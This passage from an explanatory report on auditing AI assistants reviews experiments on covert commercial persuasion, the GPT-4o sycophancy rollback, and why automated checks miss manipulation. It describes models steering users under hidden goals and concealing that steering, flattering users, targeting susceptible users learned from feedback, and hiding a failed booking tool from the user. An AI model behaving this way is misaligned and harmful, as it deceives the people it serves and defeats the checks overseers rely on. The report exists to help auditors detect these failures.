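2. Assign people at random to an assistant with the goal of promoting partner hotels, the same assistant without that goal, or an ordinary page of search results. The assistant without the goal shows how much the goal adds. The search page shows how people choose without AI.
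3. Among the people whose assistant has the goal, disclose it to some and hide it from the rest.
4. Make the choice count. People should expect to receive the hotel voucher they pick, or to spend some of their own payment on it.
5. After they have chosen, ask whether the assistant favoured anything and, if so, what. Asking earlier would put them on their guard.
6. Debrief them, which means explaining what the experiment was really about, and let them change their choice.

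### The sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran an experiment with 2,012 American readers of e-books. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive after the study. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books they saw and marked them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore as appealing as the others on average, and without steering they should have attracted about 20% of choices. An audit of a real shop has no such baseline, because advertisers decide which products to promote and may well promote their best ones.

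The experiment had five conditions:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed the sponsored books first, without labels.
- **Chat, placement only:** a chatbot showed the sponsored book first among its recommendations but described every book neutrally.
- **Chat, persuasion:** the chatbot also had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Chat, labelled persuasion:** participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
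- **Chat, concealed persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Detection accuracy | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
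| Chat, labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Putting sponsored books at the top of a search page had no detectable effect, since 22.4% is statistically indistinguishable from the 20% expected by chance. Placing them in the chat did slightly better than chance, but not significantly better than the search page. Position mattered far more in the Google shopping case, perhaps because people look further down a list when choosing one book to keep than when deciding where to click.

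Most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade, which added 34 percentage points to the rate for the same chatbot with placement alone, so the conversational format was not the cause. Salvi and colleagues divided participants among five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them. But with only about 80 people per model in each condition, the experiment could have missed quite large differences. Under open persuasion, the rates ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5, and even this gap was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

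The transcripts help explain how the chatbots steered people toward sponsored books. The chatbots praised these books glowingly in nearly every conversation, but rarely praised other books that way. Because almost everyone received this praise, it can't explain why only some people chose a sponsored book. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were tactics aimed at the competing books, such as adding caveats or describing them in flat, unappealing terms. Linking the sponsored book to the reader's own tastes also predicted a sponsored choice. These are correlations, since the models chose their tactics as each conversation developed and may have used different ones with readers who were already wavering. Still, an auditor should compare how an assistant describes all of the options, because the description of the promoted product alone may look like ordinary enthusiasm.

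### Labels and concealment

Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the warning and labels would reduce sponsored choices, but the rate fell by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that labels do nothing. The confidence interval, adjusted for multiple comparisons, runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so labels might help somewhat. The team ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the other two in February, so people in the labelled group signed up a few weeks after the comparison group. Both groups came from the same recruitment site under the same rules, so the delay probably matters little.

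The experiment shows fairly convincingly that a label does not restore the choices people would have made without persuasion. More than half of the participants in the labelled condition still picked a sponsored book, about twice the rate with placement alone. The label identified the sponsored books, but the chatbot promoted them just as strongly as before and sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

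Concealment made the chatbots less persuasive and much harder to detect. The models made fewer personal appeals and described the competing books more fully, but still attached caveats to them. The share of sponsored choices fell to 40.7%, still 14 percentage points above the share with placement alone. The share of people who reported any steering was no longer distinguishable from the share on the search page. A company worried about its reputation might willingly accept less persuasion to make detection less likely.

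### What it means to notice

The detection scores in the table need some unpacking. Participants first said whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who answered yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of those books that really had a sponsor, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. For the persuasion condition, the average is therefore roughly the product of two numbers:

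$$0.223 \times 0.801 \approx 0.179$$

About 22% of people using the conversational AI reported steering, and on average about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people who failed to detect the steering therefore didn't notice it at all. On the search page, 11.7% reported steering, but only 24% of the books they named were sponsored, barely better than guessing. If the researchers had asked only whether people noticed steering, those guesses would have looked like detection. Auditors should always ask which items people think were promoted, since the extra question takes almost no effort.

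The labelled condition is harder to interpret. Only 39.9% of participants in it reported steering, although the researchers had warned all of them. Some may have ignored the labels, and others may have seen them but not thought of disclosed advertising as "bias". Auditors who want to know whether people saw a label should ask about that directly.

If anything, participants had more reason to be suspicious than ordinary shoppers, because the recruitment site offered the study only to people who had agreed to take part in research involving deception. People may also be unreliable at reporting influence they willingly accept. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 86% of participants followed Claude's advice but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a role in their decision. This gap suggests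 that a survey in which few users report being influenced is poor evidence that few were. The 86% figure does not measure manipulation, however, since following advice is often sensible.

The persuasion did not show up in satisfaction ratings either. Participants in the persuasion condition rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5, the same as participants whose chatbot described every book neutrally and higher than the 3.85 for the search page.

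### Does keeping the book make it all right?

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them about the experiment, identified the sponsored books, and let them decide again. Under open persuasion, the share keeping their book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. It fell by almost the same amount with labels and with concealment. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had generated genuine conviction, because participants exposed to persuasion kept their books about as often as the others did, and most of those who first kept their book still kept it after being told about the experiment.

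One of the better tests of whether an influence wronged people is whether they stand by their choice once someone has explained the influence to them. A person who recognizes that they were being sold something and still wants it has a good claim to be left alone. It would be odd to insist that people were manipulated into wanting a novel they went on to enjoy.

But the result is weaker than it looks, because most people in every condition took the dollar straight away, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everybody took it. So the conviction belongs to the minority who valued their book at more than a dollar, and the experiment provides very little evidence about the rest.

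The fall of 5.2 points is also an average over all 404 participants in the condition. About 152 of them kept their book at first, and 26 of those, about one in six, gave it up after the debriefing. Five others switched the opposite way. The 152 include people who had chosen a book without a sponsor and so had learned nothing that should change their minds. If the keepers had picked sponsored books at the same rate as everyone else in the condition, and only those with sponsored books switched, more than a quarter of the keepers with sponsored books changed their minds.

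People can also stick to a choice for reasons that have little to do with endorsing it. They have already decided once, and reversing the decision means admitting that a chatbot fooled them. The models often made claims about a sponsored book's reception that the catalogue couldn't support, and they discouraged people from reading its competitors. Learning that the book was sponsored doesn't correct what the chatbot said, and someone who still believes it will naturally keep the book. On Noggle's account, manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, and this person would still be making one.

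Giving up the book also doesn't prove manipulation. The share of people who kept the book still fell by 3.2 points with placement alone, where the chatbot did not try to persuade anyone. The difference between this drop and the 5.2-point drop is well within chance. Some people evidently dislike learning that a chatbot had sponsors, regardless of what it said to them.

Keeping the book is therefore reasonable evidence that a participant was not left much worse off, as expected when sponsorship was random. It is weak evidence of how the chatbot persuaded them. A better test would correct the chatbot's unsupported claims and then offer to swap the book for any other on the list. The question is what people would have chosen without the persuasion, and hardly anyone who had come to buy a book would have chosen a dollar over every book in the shop.

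### Nine studies at Google DeepMind

The book experiment covers one harmless product in one country. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. In each country, one study dealt with public policy, one with investment and one with health supplements.

Participants gave an initial opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read information cards, and the others, split into two groups, talked to the model for at least five exchanges. In both chatbot groups, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. It was also instructed to use particular manipulative cues in the "explicit steering" group, and not to invent facts or deceive anyone in the "non-explicit steering" group. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could use some of their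 bonus payment to act on it, by donating to a campaign group, investing, or paying for a trial of a supplement. A debriefing video, followed by a compulsory quiz, explained that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

The researchers report results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In the investment studies, 327 people under explicit steering moved most of their money to the fund the model favoured and 175 did not, against 153 and 282 with the cards:

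$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{327/175}{153/282} \approx 3.4$$

Switching rose from 35% to 65%, which is an odds ratio of 3.4 but a little less than double the rate. The table gives percentages because they are easier to compare. The figures for changed opinions cover only people who initially disagreed with the cards or the model.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
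| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, so a good result in one domain does not guarantee a good result in another. The model also changed people's opinions more easily than what they did with their money. The differences in donations and in payments for supplements were not statistically significant. The difference in investments was significant, but that measure counts anyone who staked the bonus on their own final allocation, including people who had resisted the model's advice. It may partly reflect how confident people felt after talking the decision through.

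The baseline accounts for some of the pattern. The cards were one-sided too, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The effect would probably have been larger against balanced information. The health cards, which were reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive, while the investment cards gave the views of analysts. A chatbot's effect looks smaller when the cards it is compared with are more persuasive. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, which Akbulut and colleagues suspect was a side effect of the model's safety training on medical subjects.

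Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure. On policy and health, for instance, they were more willing to commit money even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. But those tests pooled the chatbot groups with the people who read cards, so they don't establish that the chatbot had more influence in one country than another. People in some countries may have been readier to sign or donate regardless of what they had read. Either way, running the test in the country where a product operates is good advice.

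### How often the model used manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and casting doubt on other sources of information. In the policy studies, an LLM judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

The 8.8% rate is striking because nobody had told the model to use such tactics, but it is not the rate for an ordinary assistant, since the model still had a covert goal. The closest estimate for an ordinary assistant comes from a side test in which language models played the participants. When the chatbot's only task was to help someone decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. In the same test, the rates were 22.3% with non-explicit steering and 64.5% with explicit steering, both more than double the rates with real people.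 Estimates of propensity from simulated conversations could therefore be very inaccurate.

The reliability of these rates depends on the judge. It had an accuracy of 94.8%, a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938 on a set of clear examples that outside experts had labelled. The researchers also built a harder test from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply, and the judge's accuracy against their labels was only 57.3%.

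The team also had experts label a small number of the difficult replies. The experts agreed more with the judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) than with the lay labellers (−0.046). Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable, if conservative, concept of each cue, but both values are close to 0, which, as with kappa, means agreement no better than chance.

The judge can probably distinguish a heavily manipulative set of conversations from a mild one, and the gap between 8.8% and 30.3% is too wide to be explained by labelling errors. The exact percentages are much less reliable, particularly for borderline replies.

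### Why more cues did not mean more influence

Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues in the policy studies. However, 49% of people changed sides, compared with 46% under non-explicit steering, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the two versions as equally helpful and gave them slightly different scores for balance (3.5 against 3.7 out of 5). These results are the main evidence for measuring propensity (the use of cues) separately from efficacy (the effect on people).

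One explanation is that some cues backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to in those where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources. If a model uses both kinds of cue, their effects may cancel out. These correlations are exploratory, however, and causation could run the other way. For example, a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

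Another possibility is that most of the persuasion came from something other than the cues. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier large experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies was among the main sources of their persuasiveness. A model with a covert goal can choose which facts to mention, and none of the eight cues covers a true but selective argument. The judge's errors would also make any real link between cues and outcomes harder to detect.

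The finding does not show that cues never matter. Explicit steering was significantly more effective than non-explicit steering at changing people's preferred supplement, and at strengthening existing preferences about both supplements and investments. The researchers did not count cues in those studies, so it is unclear whether cues caused the difference. It is therefore safer for auditors to measure both the cues a system uses and its effect on people's choices. Constant attempts to make users feel guilty are a fault worth reporting even if they fail, and a system with few cues may still influence what people choose.

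### Steering people towards worse options

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotions, such as how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three poor ones, whereas in the book experiment nobody lost much by following the chatbot. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant, and rated them again.

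One assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden objective of promoting a poor option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics. In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the first assistant, 61.4% with the second and 59.6% with the third. In the emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures for the first two assistants, but the effect size in the results matches the figures here.

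More than a quarter of the financial decisions got worse even with an assistant meant to help. Without the group that used this assistant, the researchers would have blamed manipulation for all of the switches to worse choices.

As in the policy studies, adding tactics did not make the assistant more influential, but it may have made the assistant easier to spot. In the financial group whose assistant had only the hidden objective, 13.2% of people mentioned possible ulterior motives unprompted, compared with 28.9% when the assistant also used tactics. Each group had only about 39 people, so those percentages represent roughly 5 and 11 people. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful, including 86.8% of those whose financial assistant had only the hidden objective.

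This experiment returned to the news in September 2026, when The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* covered it as a joint project of the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University. It is the same work, now published in a journal, so it should not count as a second study. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives the publication date as 14 September and reports the same authors, three assistants and 233 participants.

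The news report also says that people chose unfavourable options "five to eight times more often", but the published figure refers to odds. The largest increase in the paper was 38 percentage points. If the share choosing a poor option rose by that much, from 28% to 66%, the odds would be about five times higher, but the choice would be only a little over twice as common.

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes a cleaner test of the same idea, in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. The share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse fund, and disclosing the bank's financial interest made no difference. Because one fund always paid more, differences in taste can't explain why people chose the other. The University of Bayreuth (2026)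 describes a very similar experiment, possibly the same one, in which AI influenced decisions more than human financial advisers did, whether the advice was good or bad. Human advisers are a sensible extra baseline because regulators may care more about how a chatbot's influence compares with that of the people it replaces than about whether it has any.

### What carries over to real products

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to steer people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its studies as simulating misuse. The results show what an operator could achieve with a few lines of instructions, but not how many operators have written them. The 61% is therefore not the rate at which shopping assistants manipulate their customers.

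Steering can happen without such instructions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries framed products more positively. Many shops already offer such summaries, so this result may be closer to everyday use than the larger effects above, although it concerns a single text and not a conversation.

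The setting probably exaggerates some effects and hides others. Participants were paid volunteers making small or imaginary choices, and people may think harder before spending their own money on something expensive. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped theirs from leaving the browser window, so participants were not free to check what the chatbot told them. But real advertisers can match products to people, whereas these products were sponsored at random. The book task was a single session of about eleven minutes, so it can't show whether months of use might lead someone to distrust an assistant or rely on it completely.

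There is more evidence on persuasion in general. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants and reports that AI can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. These findings make it unlikely that the large effects in this section are an artifact of one team's study design, but they do not establish how any particular product behaves.

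To find that out, someone has to run the protocol on the product. The company can do this properly by randomly giving some users a version without the commercial instructions and comparing what they buy, return and later regret. An outside auditor can't see the instructions and so can't remove them, but can randomly assign volunteers to the assistant, a competing assistant or a search page, give everyone the same budget and shopping task, and compare how often each group chooses the operator's partner brands. Partner brands may be popular for good reasons, so the auditor can't use the 20% baseline from the book experiment and has to rely on the comparison between groups.

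Strong steering can be detected with a small sample. By the formula given earlier for feed experiments, a jump from 26.8% to 61.2% could be detected with about 30 people in each group, while the two-point rise in the earlier example needed about 6,600. A small outside team could therefore detect an assistant that steers as strongly as the ones in the book experiment, but a null result from a few hundred volunteers would not rule out weaker steering.

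## Why automated checks miss manipulative effects

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using automated tests, a trial on real users and hands-on testing by its own staff. The company released the update because the automated tests and the trial looked good, but withdrew it within days because it flattered people and validated harmful ideas. OpenAI then published a detailed account of what its checks had missed and why. Several of the reasons apply to any automated check for manipulation.

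### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviews a new model. Offline evaluations score its answers to fixed sets of questions. Safety evaluations mostly test for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff then chat with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and a small number of users receive it in an A/B test. The company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use the product.

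Offline evaluations of OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. These users were also more likely to come back each day, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

The expert testers were less happy. OpenAI says some felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources recall a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The testers may have discussed the problem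 without recording a formal objection. Neither account suggests that they predicted the worst replies or measured how common flattery was.

OpenAI chose to launch because of positive signals from users, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists some of the replies that users then reported, including one in which ChatGPT said it was proud of a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that the previous version was also too flattering, so anyone who had used it as a baseline would have underestimated the problem.

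OpenAI traced the behaviour to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even if the only evidence was a rough measure or testers' judgement. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, consider an opt-in trial phase, and explain even small updates publicly. That July, Georgetown Law pointed out that outsiders could not confirm the fixes because OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of them.

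### Nobody had included the test

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its written guidelines for the model prohibited flattery. But none of its release tests measured sycophancy, so good offline results did not show whether the model was sycophantic. Such a test was technically feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI's monitoring of live conversations had a similar gap. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

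Adding a sycophancy test may not be enough, because "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used three benchmarks that each measure a different one. The first tests whether a model abandons its answer to a maths or medical question when the user disagrees. The second counts how often the model echoes the user's opinions. The third measures excessive protection of the user's self-image, such as validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise. A model could keep to its maths answers when challenged and still praise a user for stopping their medication.

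Even the right benchmark can be scored badly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, warns that a judge looking for surface agreement may confuse politeness with endorsement. It recommends repeating each question with the user's position changed. An auditor might ask for advice once as someone who wants to lend a brother money, and again as someone who wants to refuse, with all other facts the same. If the chatbot enthusiastically supports both, it is following the user's position. This check works even when nobody knows the right answer, as is usual with personal advice.

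### When the measure favours the problem

A misleading test can do more damage than no test. The A/B test results supported releasing the flattering model because people tend to like being agreed with.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Participants also considered the sycophantic replies more trustworthy and were more likely to want to use that AI again, according to Stanford (2026). A product team that compared a sycophantic version with a less sycophantic one on trust and return visits would therefore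 have picked the sycophantic version, despite its effect on users' willingness to repair conflicts.

Asking users about flattery wouldn't necessarily reveal its effects on them. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. User ratings may also miss harmful effects, since Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

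Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule expert testers' vibe checks. That seems right, even though expert testers aren't always more reliable. If testers suspect that a model is too agreeable, high user ratings can't settle the question, because one would expect high ratings whether the testers are right or wrong. A drop in complaints about factual errors would have been more informative, since flattery alone is less likely to produce one.

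### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already simulated the effects this kind of training signal could have. They had Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained model, talk to users played by a second language model, which also gave the users' positive or negative feedback. The researchers repeatedly retrained the first model to produce more of the replies that received positive feedback.

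In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. Most users rated sound advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from background information and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else sound advice.

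Williams and colleagues then ran the trained models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Scores often did not increase, even for models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behaviour. When such users made up 2% of the therapy model's training users, its scores did not differ from the original model's. The tests probably missed the bad behaviour because the models directed it at susceptible users, and the tests contained none of the cues that marked a user as susceptible.

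The experiment shows that user feedback can teach a model to target susceptible users, but not that any company's product does so. The feedback was artificial, and the background information described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. However, the model still learned to target them when this description was left out. Extra safety training and filtering of the training data helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Companies' later attempts to reduce sycophancy have worked better, by their own measurements.

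### Nothing wrong with any one message

Some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced would look innocent in a transcript. In another setting, an assistant's tool for booking flights failed. Admitting this got bad ratings, so the assistant learned to avoid the subject, sometimes by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A travel agent who could still make the booking might reasonably ask that, but here the question was manipulative because it drew attention away from an error message that the user never saw. Chatbots that gave advice on risky choices similarly learned to leave out the disadvantages.

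LLM judges recognised open encouragement of harmful behaviour but could miss these subtler cases. A judge can't detect an omission without information about what the reply should have included. Auditors can supply a record of the assistant's actions, such as failed bookings, or a list of the facts that an honest answer to each question would include. Writing such a list takes more work than writing a general instruction to look for manipulation, and it requires someone who knows the subject.

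An effect can also build up over a conversation even if no single reply is objectionable. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising chatbots for users' well-being, describes how emotional support can turn into endorsement. In reported cases of delusion, users said they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who later read the exchanges described how ordinary supportive language became part of the user's evidence for the delusion. An automated judge that scored each message separately would probably have passed many of them.

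Newer tests are designed to capture this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes evaluations in which a simulated user responds to the model's replies, so the conversation can go wrong in ways a fixed script would not allow. These evaluations also check every reply, whereas the company's standard tests check only the last one. But they cover one conversation at a time, so they can miss effects that build up when a user returns to the same chatbot every day for months.

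### The same words to a different person

Whether a reply is manipulative can depend on who receives it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an airline passenger who is choosing between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund and says money is extremely tight. Without a hidden goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline's standing instructions were to promote the voucher, the assistant recommended the voucher because money was tight.

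The researchers built 540 such scenarios and ran them on 15 models. In each, they gave the model the goal of promoting the option it would not have recommended on its own. They also paired every disclosure with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now", to check whether the model was exploiting vulnerability in particular. Fourteen models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or money worries to do so more than they used the opposite disclosures.

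Jiang and colleagues then tested whether software could distinguish these replies from ordinary sales talk. Their test sets contained equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. LLM judges without special training reached at most 62% accuracy on average. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79% when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message.

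A further test shows the value of the message most clearly. The researchers kept each reply the same but replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, and found 4,226 replies that exploited the customer under one version of the message but not the other. A detector given only the reply did no better than chance on these, while one given both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time. LLM judges supplied the labels, so the 96% partly measures agreement between programs, but a tool given only the chatbot's side of a conversation still lacks information it needs.

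The trained detectors also did worse on replies to vulnerable customers, where mistakes matter most. When tested on the same models whose replies they had trained on, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers and 8% to 16% of those to the matched customers, a difference that an overall accuracy figure would not show. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this happens because a kind reply to someone in distress also mentions their situation, and so shares many words with an exploitative one.

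Many tests include no information about the user because the auditor starts each conversation from a blank account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that personalisation raised sycophancy more than any other feature of deployment it measured. Conversations that revealed a persona increased inappropriate agreement even when the persona belonged to someone else, whereas a long analytical text slightly reduced it. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT's memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. Auditors should therefore run the same questions on both blank accounts and accounts with a realistic history.

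### A large effect on very few people

When an effect is confined to a small group, averages can hide it almost completely. Suppose that 20% of users follow a piece of bad advice from the current version of a chatbot. A new version changes nothing for 98% of users, but among the other 2% it raises the share to 70%. The new average is

$$0.98 \times 20\% + 0.02 \times 70\% = 21\%$$

An effect of 50 percentage points has become a rise of 1 point. By the formula used earlier for feed experiments, an A/B test would need about 26,000 users in each group to detect it reliably. A large company can recruit that many, but its staff would see a one-point rise and might reasonably decide it didn't matter.

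If the team knew who the susceptible users were, it could compare them directly. By the same formula, it would need only about 12 of them per group, roughly as many as a random sample of 600 users would contain. Even if only half the people it picked out were susceptible, the difference among them would still be 25 points, and about 50 people per group would be enough.

Average satisfaction can rise even when a new version makes some users much less satisfied. If the new version raises satisfaction by 2 points for 98% of users and lowers it by 50 points for the other 2%, the average goes up by almost a point.

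The groups of most concern may be much smaller than 2%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), emotional dependency and distress are hard to measure partly because they appear to be rare. Rarity also leads to the false alarms described earlier for conversation screening, so making a detector more sensitive isn't enough to make up for the small numbers.

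### Can software predict who will change their mind?

Most of these failures would matter less if software could estimate a conversation's effect on the user from its transcript. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

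The researchers first applied several existing tools for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the transcripts. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the best predictor, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. The tools may still be good at finding manipulative language, which they were designed to do. But Akbulut and colleagues also found that the use of manipulative cues is a poor guide to their influence.

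Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for about 15% to 21% of the variation. That is much better than the detection tools did, but the predictions were still off by about 14 to 17 points on average. People's ratings moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everybody would have produced a similar error.

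GPT-4o slightly underestimated how much people's ratings would rise, while Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated it. Giving the models participants' demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve their predictions, which suggests that it may be hard to predict which users are susceptible. The study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, and it avoided high-stakes subjects. For now, such predictions might help an auditor decide which conversations to read first, but they can't replace measuring what people believe or do.

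### What better tests would fix

A missing test is the easiest failure to correct, and OpenAI's later results suggest that correcting it can substantially reduce sycophancy. For GPT-5, the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training. On fixed test conversations, the main model scored 0.052, down from 0.145 for GPT-4o. A model trained to lower a score will usually do well on similar tests, so the early A/B tests, which used random samples of replies to real users, are more convincing. In those samples, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and they cover only the behaviour that its scoring detected.

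OpenAI has since widened its tests. In October 2025 it introduced new evaluation sets alongside work with more than 170 mental health experts, and in 2026 it began publishing separate results for users under 18. Jiang and colleagues found no significant targeting of vulnerable customers by the two newest GPT models they tested, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, but the newest Gemini model in the study was much more likely to exploit distress and money worries when it had a hidden goal. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour, but auditors can't assume that the developer of a given model has done so.

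Subgroup analysis would solve much of the dilution problem if the team chooses the groups before looking at the results. With the usual 5% threshold, a team that checks twenty unrelated groups has about a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect. A harder problem is that the company has to infer who is lonely, distressed or short of money, and someone could use a list of those people to exploit them. Asking volunteers to describe their own circumstances avoids some of that risk, though the people who are worst off may be the least likely to volunteer.

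Longer observation would help detect effects that accumulate. OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may also use ChatGPT more. A company could learn more by keeping a random group of users on the older version for several months and comparing them with users of the new one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the study's researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks in very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and loosely designed, and the idea lapsed for months. While a company waits for stronger evidence, people keep using a product that may be harming them.

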